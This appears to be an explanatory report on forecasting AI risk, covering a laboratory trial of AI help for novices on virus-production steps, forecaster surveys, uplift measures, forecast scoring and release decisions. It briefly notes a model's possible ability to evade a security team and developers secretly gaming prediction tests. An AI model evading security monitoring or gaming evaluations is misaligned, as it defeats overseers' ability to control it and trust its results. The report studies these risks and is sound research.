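The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers recorded. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The main result rests on only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the control group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 18%). The trial is therefore decent evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

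The study also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and had them do the steps as separate tasks, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But they had only eight weeks, and many were slow to learn how to use the models well, which made it harder.

### How the trial changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

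The forecasters did think such trials were relevant to the risk. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median probability for the outbreak would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%.

The starting figure of 0.3% is oddly low given the earlier study. Active Site first approached the Forecasting Research Institute about the survey in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. According to the earlier study's experts, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because different people answered slightly different questions, but a fivefold increase in risk should have made the later survey's starting figure at least somewhat higher.

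A likely explanation is that people who expect an ability after 2030 imagine much else changing along with it. When asked to suppose that AI has the ability by 2026, they may picture a model that is also an excellent laboratory teacher, though a model passed the test without being one. The survey's organiser can limit this problem by describing what else AI can and cannot do in the scenario, and by asking again once a model reaches the milestone.

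### Why test scores and practical help diverged

Forecasters made opposite errors in the two studies. AI matched the virologists on the test at least five years earlier than the median participant expected, but the share of novices who completed the core tasks with AI was about a fifth of the forecast. Someone who corrected only for the first error would have overestimated the risk, while relying only on the trial might mean missing how quickly the models were improving. The errors partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect that in future.

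A 2026 study of work done entirely on computers found much more uplift. Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). But people using the models still did worse than the models could do alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average of 22%, while the latest models scored 55–61% without human help.

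Part of the gap in the laboratory comes from tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one.

But some of the failures came from bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined how people chose materials for the DNA task, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 people with a chance of succeeding at the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41%)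 did. Using the original count of 56, the success rate would be 21%.

If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who caught a model's mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that wrong advice could have hidden a substantial effect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

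Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, but more than half managed it without AI. But few people in either group could produce the virus, even though Active Site considers it simpler to make than influenza.

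The forecasters may therefore have overcorrected after the trial. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, but one more success in a group of 77 would raise the rate by about the width of that range. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about three points. Because newer models give better advice, a result above the forecast is more likely than one below it.

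### From practical help to annual risk

Even a precise measure of uplift leaves out who would misuse the skill and what would happen next. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a model of attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. It has six inputs:

- the number of people with each level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus
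- the share whom the authorities would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then supposes that a randomised trial finds AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was that the chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

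The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and from 0.15% to 13% after it. The top of the first range is above the central estimate of the second, so the model is better for estimating the direction and rough size of the change than the level before or after it.

A laboratory trial can supply only a small part of the answer, mainly evidence about the share of people who could make a virus. Righetti also assumes that graduates would become twice as likely to try, which no trial of this kind can check. The 2025 trial is too small to settle even the share who could succeed. The upper end of its 95% interval for the core tasks is a 2.62-fold increase in success with AI, which would raise the control group's 6.6% success rate to about 17%, a gain of more than 10 percentage points. Making influenza would be harder than the trial's tasks, so even that gain would not necessarily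 meet Righetti's threshold.

### Predicting uplift for a new model

Trials with people take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict the uplift from a new model. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A regression then relates the ratios from earlier trials to the benchmark scores of the models in those trials:

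U ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Once researchers have estimated the weights β, they can put in a new model's scores and get a predicted uplift within hours. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passes a threshold set in advance.

There is not yet enough data to forecast added harm well. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published uplift studies of harmful tasks, and only five have a usable ratio. The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but the next system card reported 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. The three comparable figures for a written task on reconstructing a virus are 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Three points are enough to fit a line, but not to estimate separate weights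 for several benchmarks.

The laboratory trial shows how such a prediction could fail. Opus 4, one of the models available to participants, had an uplift on written tasks of 1.82 in one study and 2.5 in another. In the laboratory, the ratio was 0.79 for the core tasks and about 1.4 for a typical task. Researchers should therefore fit written and physical work separately.

The ratio can mislead because it depends heavily on how well people do without AI. More than half of the control group could grow cells, so the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. If nobody succeeds without AI, any success with it makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. But in a small trial, a control group can score zero by chance. A forecaster should look at both success rates as well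 as the ratio.

METR (2026) proposes running a trial about every six months to check the conclusions drawn from benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while the two biology benchmarks METR compares it with cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Skilled staff were harder to find than money, and the trial took four people more than a year. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

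Low success rates still require large trials, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, over three times as many as Active Site had. Scoring the intermediate steps would give more information from the same number of people. Repeating the trials with the same design would also start to provide the comparable series that the regression lacks.

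### LEAP's forecasts of major harms

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel answered questions directly about harm. One question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

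Assuming the event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters see an even chance that it happens by 2035 and a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' median 62% chance of the event by 2050 gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These estimates are more useful to a planner than the 62%, though combining medians from two questions is only approximate.

The panel also compared slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the median expert's figures. "Catastrophe" here means an AI-related event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

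| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

To turn these into an overall forecast, a planner needs a probability for each scenario. The panel's 23% for "rapid" is a predicted share of votes, so it can't be used as that scenario's probability. The planner would also need the risk under moderate progress, which covers many of the futures between the two columns.

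The cybercrime question is the closest to the head of security's problem. Experts expect losses in 2028 to be 43% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The same increase would raise the company's hypothetical 4% baseline to 5.7%, well below the 10% in the example. But many panelists expected fraud and impersonation to cause much of the increase, and fraud can raise total losses without making a network takeover more likely. The head of security would learn more by asking the panel about takeovers at companies of a similar size.

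### Risks too small to check

Critics have good reason to doubt a figure like 0.3%. If one forecaster put the annual risk of an epidemic at a constant 0.3% and another put it at a constant 1.5%, 190 years without an epidemic would be only about ten times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Righetti accepts that past events provide little check on forecasts of rare attacks and notes that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even when using similar models.

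Forecasters disagreed widely here too, which the median doesn't show. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in the trial survey was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

One option is to score the parts of the forecast that resolve soon, as Parry and colleagues did with the trial. This exposes people who misjudge what novices or models can do, but it is much less useful for judging estimates of the final risk. The 15 people who forecast the trial best had a median risk estimate of 0.18% instead of 0.3%, a small difference compared with the spread of opinion. Estimates converged after the trial, but participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so their agreement is not strong evidence of accuracy.

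People may also judge a change in risk better than its level. The 2025 study's experts expected a fivefold increase, Righetti's model gives an increase of about sevenfold, and the median estimates from the model's reviewers give a sixfold increase. These estimates are less independent than they look, because Righetti co-authored the 2025 study, used forecasting survey data in the model, and had the Forecasting Research Institute's help with the review. The estimates also concern different events and different AI abilities.

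The most persuasive defence of giving a number is that developers make a judgement about the risk even if they don't state one. A developer that adds no safeguard has in effect decided that the risk is too small to justify one, and an explicit estimate at least lets others see which assumption to challenge. That is a reason to publish the whole range and the steps behind it, with the untested inputs marked, rather than a single figure such as 0.3%.

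## Scoring forecasts and learning from errors

Most capability forecasts resolve soon enough to score, unlike an estimate of a 0.3% annual risk of an epidemic, which nobody can check within a few years. The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For a benchmark score or a date, forecasters usually give percentiles, which need a different measure.

### Scoring percentiles

The usual measure is the pinball loss. Suppose the forecaster's percentile at level τ is q (τ is 0.5 for the median and 0.9 for the 90th percentile), and the outcome is y:

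loss = τ(y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

A lower loss is better. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for Cybench was 62% and the outcome was 82%, so the loss was 0.5 × 20 = 10.

Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the percentile they actually believe. Raising q by one point lowers the penalty by τ if the outcome is higher and raises it by 1 − τ if the outcome is lower. These expected changes cancel out when the outcome has a probability of τ of falling below q, which is the definition of the percentile.

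The median's loss doesn't show whether a forecaster knew how uncertain the outcome was. Here are two invented Cybench forecasts with the same median:

| Forecaster | 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Average loss if the outcome is 82% | Average loss if it is 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50, 62, 74 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Wide | 40, 62, 88 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

Both forecasts lose 10 on the median when the outcome is 82%, but the wide one assigned that outcome more probability. When the outcome is close to the median, the narrow forecast scores better. Scoring more percentiles tests more of the distribution.

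A loss of 10 percentage points can't be averaged with a loss of $7 billion, so a scorer can divide each loss by that of a baseline. For the AI Digest survey, a simple baseline is that nothing changes after the last known value (counting o3's scores):

| Quantity | Median forecast's loss ÷ no-change loss |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.04 |
| RE-Bench | 0.06 |
| OSWorld | 0.26 |
| Cybench | 0.43 |
| AI company revenue | 0.56 |
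| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.77 |
| Public concern about technology | 7.9 |

Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench missed by the most points, but its loss was still less than half that of predicting no change. Only the forecast of public concern did worse than this no-change baseline, though a trend line would have been harder to beat.

Scoring forecasts of dates can favor the forecaster whose median was further off. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Eli Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. If it happens in January 2030, Lifland's median will be exactly right and Kokotajlo's more than two years early. But Lifland's average loss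 will be 1.4 years and Kokotajlo's 0.5, because Lifland's 90th percentile is so far from the outcome. Asking forecasters for the probability that the milestone is reached by each of several dates avoids this problem, and also allows for the possibility that it never is.

### Scoring the cyber-range question

The head of security's question about a hardened network had that form, and it resolved "yes" before the first of its three dates. The table shows scores for three invented forecasts from April and for an invented baseline based on a simple trend.

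| | Chance by end of 2026, 2027, 2028 | Brier score, 2026 | Average Brier score, all dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 15%, 45%, 70% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Forecaster B | 45%, 70%, 85% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Forecaster C | 80%, 90%, 95% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 40%, 65%, 80% | 0.36 | 0.17 |

A did worse than the baseline, B slightly better and C much better. But C may give 80% to every question about AI progress. The three dates also count as only one success, because one event settled them all.

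### How little a few questions prove

Ten questions about ten different benchmarks have a similar problem, because the scores may all reflect one underlying capability, as Epoch AI suggests. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, ten questions provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than two would. More benchmarks from the same year therefore add little, and forecasters need questions from different periods and about different causes.

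Even when questions are independent, it takes many of them to tell forecasters apart. Suppose each event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question. A tournament would need about 660 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If each event instead had an 80% chance, it would take about 56 questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 80% from one who always says 50%.

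Luck also produces impressive records when many people take part. If 421 people guessed at random on ten independent yes/no questions, about 23 of them would get at least eight right. In the real survey, Ajeya Cotra came third, but her time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon proved too low.

Rankings should compare people who had the same information. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, but 8th of the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced o3. Two colleagues came 10th and 16th. These are good results for a group known for predicting fast progress, though the published rankings include only staff who chose to publish their names.

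### Testing a method on the past

A backtest lets a forecaster try a method without waiting years for results. The forecaster picks a past date, sets aside everything published after it, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates shows how well the method works in different conditions.

By 31 January 2026, the cutoff for this example forecast, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, at a horizon of 320 minutes on its new test and had published three doubling times. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of 6.9 hours for that date, 131 days predicts 7.8 hours, and 89 days predicts 9.4 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The fastest trend came closest, but the estimate was too imprecise to show which trend was right.

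A change in the test can look like a forecasting error. On METR's old test, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which together predict a later horizon of 6.5 hours. Someone who compared that with the 12 hours measured on the new test would find an error of 5.5 hours, but about 1.3 hours of it come from switching tests.

A backtest that relies on a combined index should use an archived copy, or refit the index with only the scores that were public at the cutoff. Epoch AI fits its capabilities index to 59 benchmarks at once, so a new result can change the estimate for an old model. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*.

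Later knowledge can also leak in through the questions. *Backtest* is a small personal project that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 past questions. Its author discloses, which is unusual, that he or she already knew the answers when writing the questions. Sixteen of them resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew nothing about the subject could have earned a Brier score of 0.17 by answering 70% every time. The outcomes may also have appeared in an AI forecaster's training data.

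The hardest leak to spot occurs when forecasters choose their method. A forecaster who tries all three METR trends and reports only the 89-day one has used the outcome to choose the method. A fairer procedure is to choose the method using early cutoff dates, then test it once on later ones.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a single course of events month by month and gave no probabilities for its steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, therefore graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by estimating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the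 predicted pace.

In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in a note added in July, and to a range of 70–90% in their August review. Individual results varied widely. The best SWE-Bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the scenario's prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

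A probability score can't distinguish a forecast that has the right events at the wrong speed from one that is wrong altogether. Comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace can, and it also suggests how to correct the forecast. The AI 2027 scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

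The correction assumes a constant pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Progress since April 2025 can be behind the scenario's schedule on average even if its current speed is ahead.

Pace also doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident, because someone who gave the scenario a 5% chance would get the same grade as someone who gave it 90%.

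Forecasters who grade their own predictions also choose what to count. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The mean pace across all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%, but the forecasters averaged by category instead because they thought computing power was less central. For time horizons, the pace was 104% against a typical run of their original model but 66% against the curve they had published, which contained an error.

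Their estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their figure for early 2025. METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI, came out after the scenario. The grade is therefore low partly because the starting figure was too high.

There is little sign that they inflated their own score. They published the alternatives and the error, and their headline figure was lower than the plain average. An outside grader would still be better. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another writer's predictions and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

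### Tracing an error to its source

Forecasters learn more from a bad score if they can find which assumption caused it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors forecast makes this possible because it stated its inputs. Its central date for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges about two decades too late. The milestone hasn't arrived, so that judgment compares the forecast with newer ones, but the inputs can already be checked against what happened.

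Cotra correctly treated growth in computation as the main driver of progress, and came close on both how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. But she underestimated algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers train an equally good AI system with less computation. She assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but it grew about 200%, tripling each year.

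Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear score. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, and the other 70% would have remained without it. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system was an easy task.

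Newer estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times of six to eight months.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters. *Takeoff speeds update*, a report card on Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, does this:

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
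| Lower estimate of the computation required | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The faster growth comes from measured trends, but the lower requirement depends on a guess that 2024 AI systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, so it deserves less confidence. After allowing for a range of scenarios, the report card gives an average date of about 2030.

Other inputs may have been wrong too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a reader's doubt about Cotra's estimate of how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain. The estimate rested largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provided little evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

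A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests a different cause: social pressure may have largely determined the final date. If so, correcting one input would have led the forecaster to adjust another until the date looked reasonable again. Nobody can test this now. Future forecasters can guard against it by recording each input and the reason for it before calculating the result, and by logging every later change.

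Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. A quick test of how much each input changed the forecast date would have shown that algorithmic progress needed more work.

### Frequent tournaments

Forecasters can find such errors sooner if their questions resolve sooner. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The organisers would use standard wording, record the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster, and look for early results that predict later ones. They would also try to use forecasters' track records to weight their longer-range forecasts.

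The precedent is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It identified people and methods that clearly beat the baselines. Repeated rounds can also show which forecasters learn. In Jacob Steinhardt's contest, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

The plan to weight longer-range forecasts by forecasters' short-run accuracy is the weakest part. In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, people's short-run accuracy barely correlated with how much risk they saw by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. With 38 resolved questions, many of them not about AI, the measure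 of skill may have been too noisy to reveal a link. But even a perfect measure would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that someone well calibrated on clear, short-range questions can be poorly calibrated on vague, long-range ones.

This objection doesn't weaken the case for using tournaments over the period they cover. The head of security's programme takes a year, so a forecasting record on questions that resolve in six to 24 months is relevant to it. Six-month rounds would also produce six separate periods in three years, which would help with the dependence problem more than adding benchmarks to one round. If AI research speeds up sharply in 2027, the 24-month questions will resolve too late to help, so the organisers should start with the shortest ones.

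### When to update and when to withdraw

A reasonable schedule is to check new test results every month, make a fresh forecast every quarter, and score all resolved questions once a year. A fixed schedule makes it harder to put off an unwelcome revision. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The second came late, in August, and the METR report prompted another in November. thezvi argues that many people who changed their forecasts after that report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing.

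Some events call for a review without waiting for the next date:

- The outcome passes the forecast early, as o3's FrontierMath score did.
- Something happens that the forecast made very unlikely, such as, for the AI Futures Project's August model, the speed-up at Anthropic.
- A measured input turns out to be far from the assumed one, as with algorithmic progress in Biological Anchors.
- The test changes, reaches its ceiling or stops, or a developer redefines the risk tier in the question.

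The forecaster should withdraw the forecast if its reasoning no longer holds, but a single surprise may be chance. Someone who watches 20 independent indicators, each with a 4% chance of a false alarm, has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. It can also be unclear whether a forecast has resolved. Planned Obsolescence reports that when Cotra reviewed her 2026 predictions five months early, one that she thought had clearly failed turned out to be more ambiguous. That prediction was about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal.

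A withdrawn forecast should stay on the record with its date and the reason for withdrawal. Otherwise forecasters could improve their scores by deleting their mistakes. One fair rule is to score the forecast in effect on each day and average the scores. If Forecaster A had stayed at 15% for the first five of the eight months before AISI's announcement and then moved to 60%, A's Brier score would be 0.51. That is better than the 0.72 for never updating, but worse than the baseline's 0.36.

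## Using forecasts in release and policy decisions

How high a probability must be before a developer or an official acts on it depends on what they would give up by acting and what they could lose by waiting. They can't work out that threshold from a good forecasting track record.

### When to start building a safeguard

Suppose a developer plans to release its next model in nine months, and the model may cross a threshold at which it could help users break into company networks. A safeguard takes nine months to build and costs 1 unit. Releasing a dangerous model without it costs 20. If the developer starts today, the safeguard will be ready on release day. If it doesn't, its expected loss is 20 times p, the probability that the model crosses the threshold. It should start if:

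p × 20 > 1, which means p > 5%

The break-even probability is the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents, so other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| As above | 5% |
| The safeguard prevents only half the loss | 10% |
| The loss is 40 | 2.5% |
| The developer will need the safeguard later anyway, and starting early adds only 0.3 to its cost | 1.5% |

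The loss figure should allow for the chance that nobody exploits the model. In the head of security's example, which uses invented figures, a model that reaches the milestone raises the annual chance of a network takeover from 4% to 10%. If a takeover costs 100 times as much as the protection programme, a year without protection from such a model adds an expected loss of six times the programme's cost. The programme therefore breaks even when the probability of a model reaching the milestone is about 17%.

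The head of security also can't plan around a release date, because any developer's model might reach the milestone before the programme is finished. In that case, starting now would shorten the company's exposure but not prevent it. A high chance of early arrival is therefore a reason to also buy something that can be set up sooner, such as a contract with a firm that monitors the network at night.

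When the break-even point is 5%, decision-makers don't need to tell a 23% chance from a 28% chance. Critics often call numerical forecasts falsely precise because nobody can make such distinctions, but they rarely affect the decision here. If reasonable estimates run from 10% to 40%, they all favor building the safeguard. If they run from 4% to 6%, the choice hardly matters. Building the safeguard when the true chance is 4% wastes 0.2 units on average, compared with 4 units for failing to build it when the true chance is 25%.

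By the same arithmetic, more forecasting is useless when every reasonable estimate is far above the break-even point. The developer should then start building and spend nothing on a better estimate.

### Correcting a forecaster who runs late

Forecasters have underestimated most measures of AI progress since 2021. Suppose a developer checks its forecaster's past forecasts about AI tests and finds that milestones arrived in about half the forecast time. The corrected chance of reaching a milestone in the next nine months is then the chance the forecaster gave for the next 18.

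| Stated chance within 9 months | Stated chance within 18 months | Decision as stated | Decision after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Wait | Wait |
| 4% | 12% | Wait | Start |
| 10% | 25% | Start | Start |

The correction changes only the middle decision, and it does so even if the developer is unsure that the old bias persists. If there is a one-in-three chance that the forecaster still predicts milestones too late, the combined probability is ⅔ × 4% + ⅓ × 12% = 6.7%, which is above 5%.

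Any correction for a forecaster's past errors has to be based on similar questions, because the people who underestimated benchmark scores in 2025 overestimated public concern. The developer should also ask whether the forecaster has already adjusted for those errors, since correcting twice would make the predicted date too early.

### Deciding whether to release a model

If a developer wrongly forecasts that a future model will be dangerous, the only loss is the money and effort spent on an unneeded safeguard. Holding back a finished model is a much greater loss, but by then the developer can test the model and no longer has to forecast most of its abilities. It still has to predict how the model will behave after release, because users will try things that no tester tried and build better tools around it. If the weights are open, nobody can withdraw the model in response to what users discover.

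Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a way to check whether a developer can make such predictions. In a "prediction evaluation", someone who has seen a model's results on one set of tests predicts its results on another. A regulator could run one as follows:

1. The developer submits the model with its own test results.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind, with more varied tasks or different tools.
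3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer's staff, in a monitored room where they cannot run the model on them.
4. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each task.
5. The regulator runs the tests and compares.

If a developer's predictions are hardly better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations, and its safety assurances deserve less trust. Chan suggests a regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

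A developer can do the same thing privately by writing down its predictions before each round of tests. Suppose it gives a model a 5% chance on each of 20 hacking tasks. It should expect one success. If the tasks were independent, three or more successes would happen by luck about 8% of the time, and six or more about once in 3,000 times. Success on one task makes success on others more likely, so six successes would be less unlikely than this calculation implies, but still a good reason to delay the release and test related skills. The developer should decide in advance how many successes count as a surprise, because it is easy to explain away a result after seeing it.

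GPT-6 Astra's success on Zero Energy was a surprise of this kind. AISI and anyone else who expected the network to remain unbeaten through 2026 should now trust their other predictions about the model less, including those about its ability to evade a security team.

Beating chance is often too low a standard for a developer's forecasts of its model's performance. If the model fails 80% of the tasks, someone who always predicts failure will be right 80% of the time. Chan proposes comparing the developer's forecasts with those of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training computation. The developer knows the model in more detail, so its forecasts should be more accurate.

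Scoring can also encourage developers to make predictions they don't believe. Regulators may want to penalize underestimates more heavily, because a model that is more capable than expected does more damage. But if the penalty for wrongly predicting failure is three times the penalty for wrongly predicting success, a developer gets the best expected score by predicting success whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 25%. Regulators then learn little about what the developer believes. Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the prediction, and looking for developers who repeatedly overestimate. A simpler remedy is to score both errors equally and account for the extra caution in the decision rule, where the loss of 20 already represents it.

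Developers could also cheat by running the new tests in secret, or by adjusting the results if they run the final tests themselves. The temptation is greatest when a regulator's approval depends on the score.

Chan raises the more basic objection that a developer could skip the predictions and spend the same effort on more tests. Everyone might also predict badly, in which case the scores wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report as finding that new capabilities are "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Regulators therefore have good reason to try the method on a small scale before making approval depend on it. These objections matter less for private use, because a developer that is about to run the tests anyway can write down its predictions in an hour or two.

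### The forecasting duty in the EU Code of Practice

Lawmakers have to look further ahead than developers, because a rule takes years to write and then applies to models that don't exist yet. Rules can also contain unstated forecasts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, was written for about five to 15 companies. In a statement published with it, the experts who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models might pass the AI Act's threshold within a few years.

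A simple trend would have given the same warning. If the computation used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, the leading models in two years will use 25 times as much as today's. The drafters recommended updating the Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years, so the Commission may need emergency updates more often than the drafters hoped.

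The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

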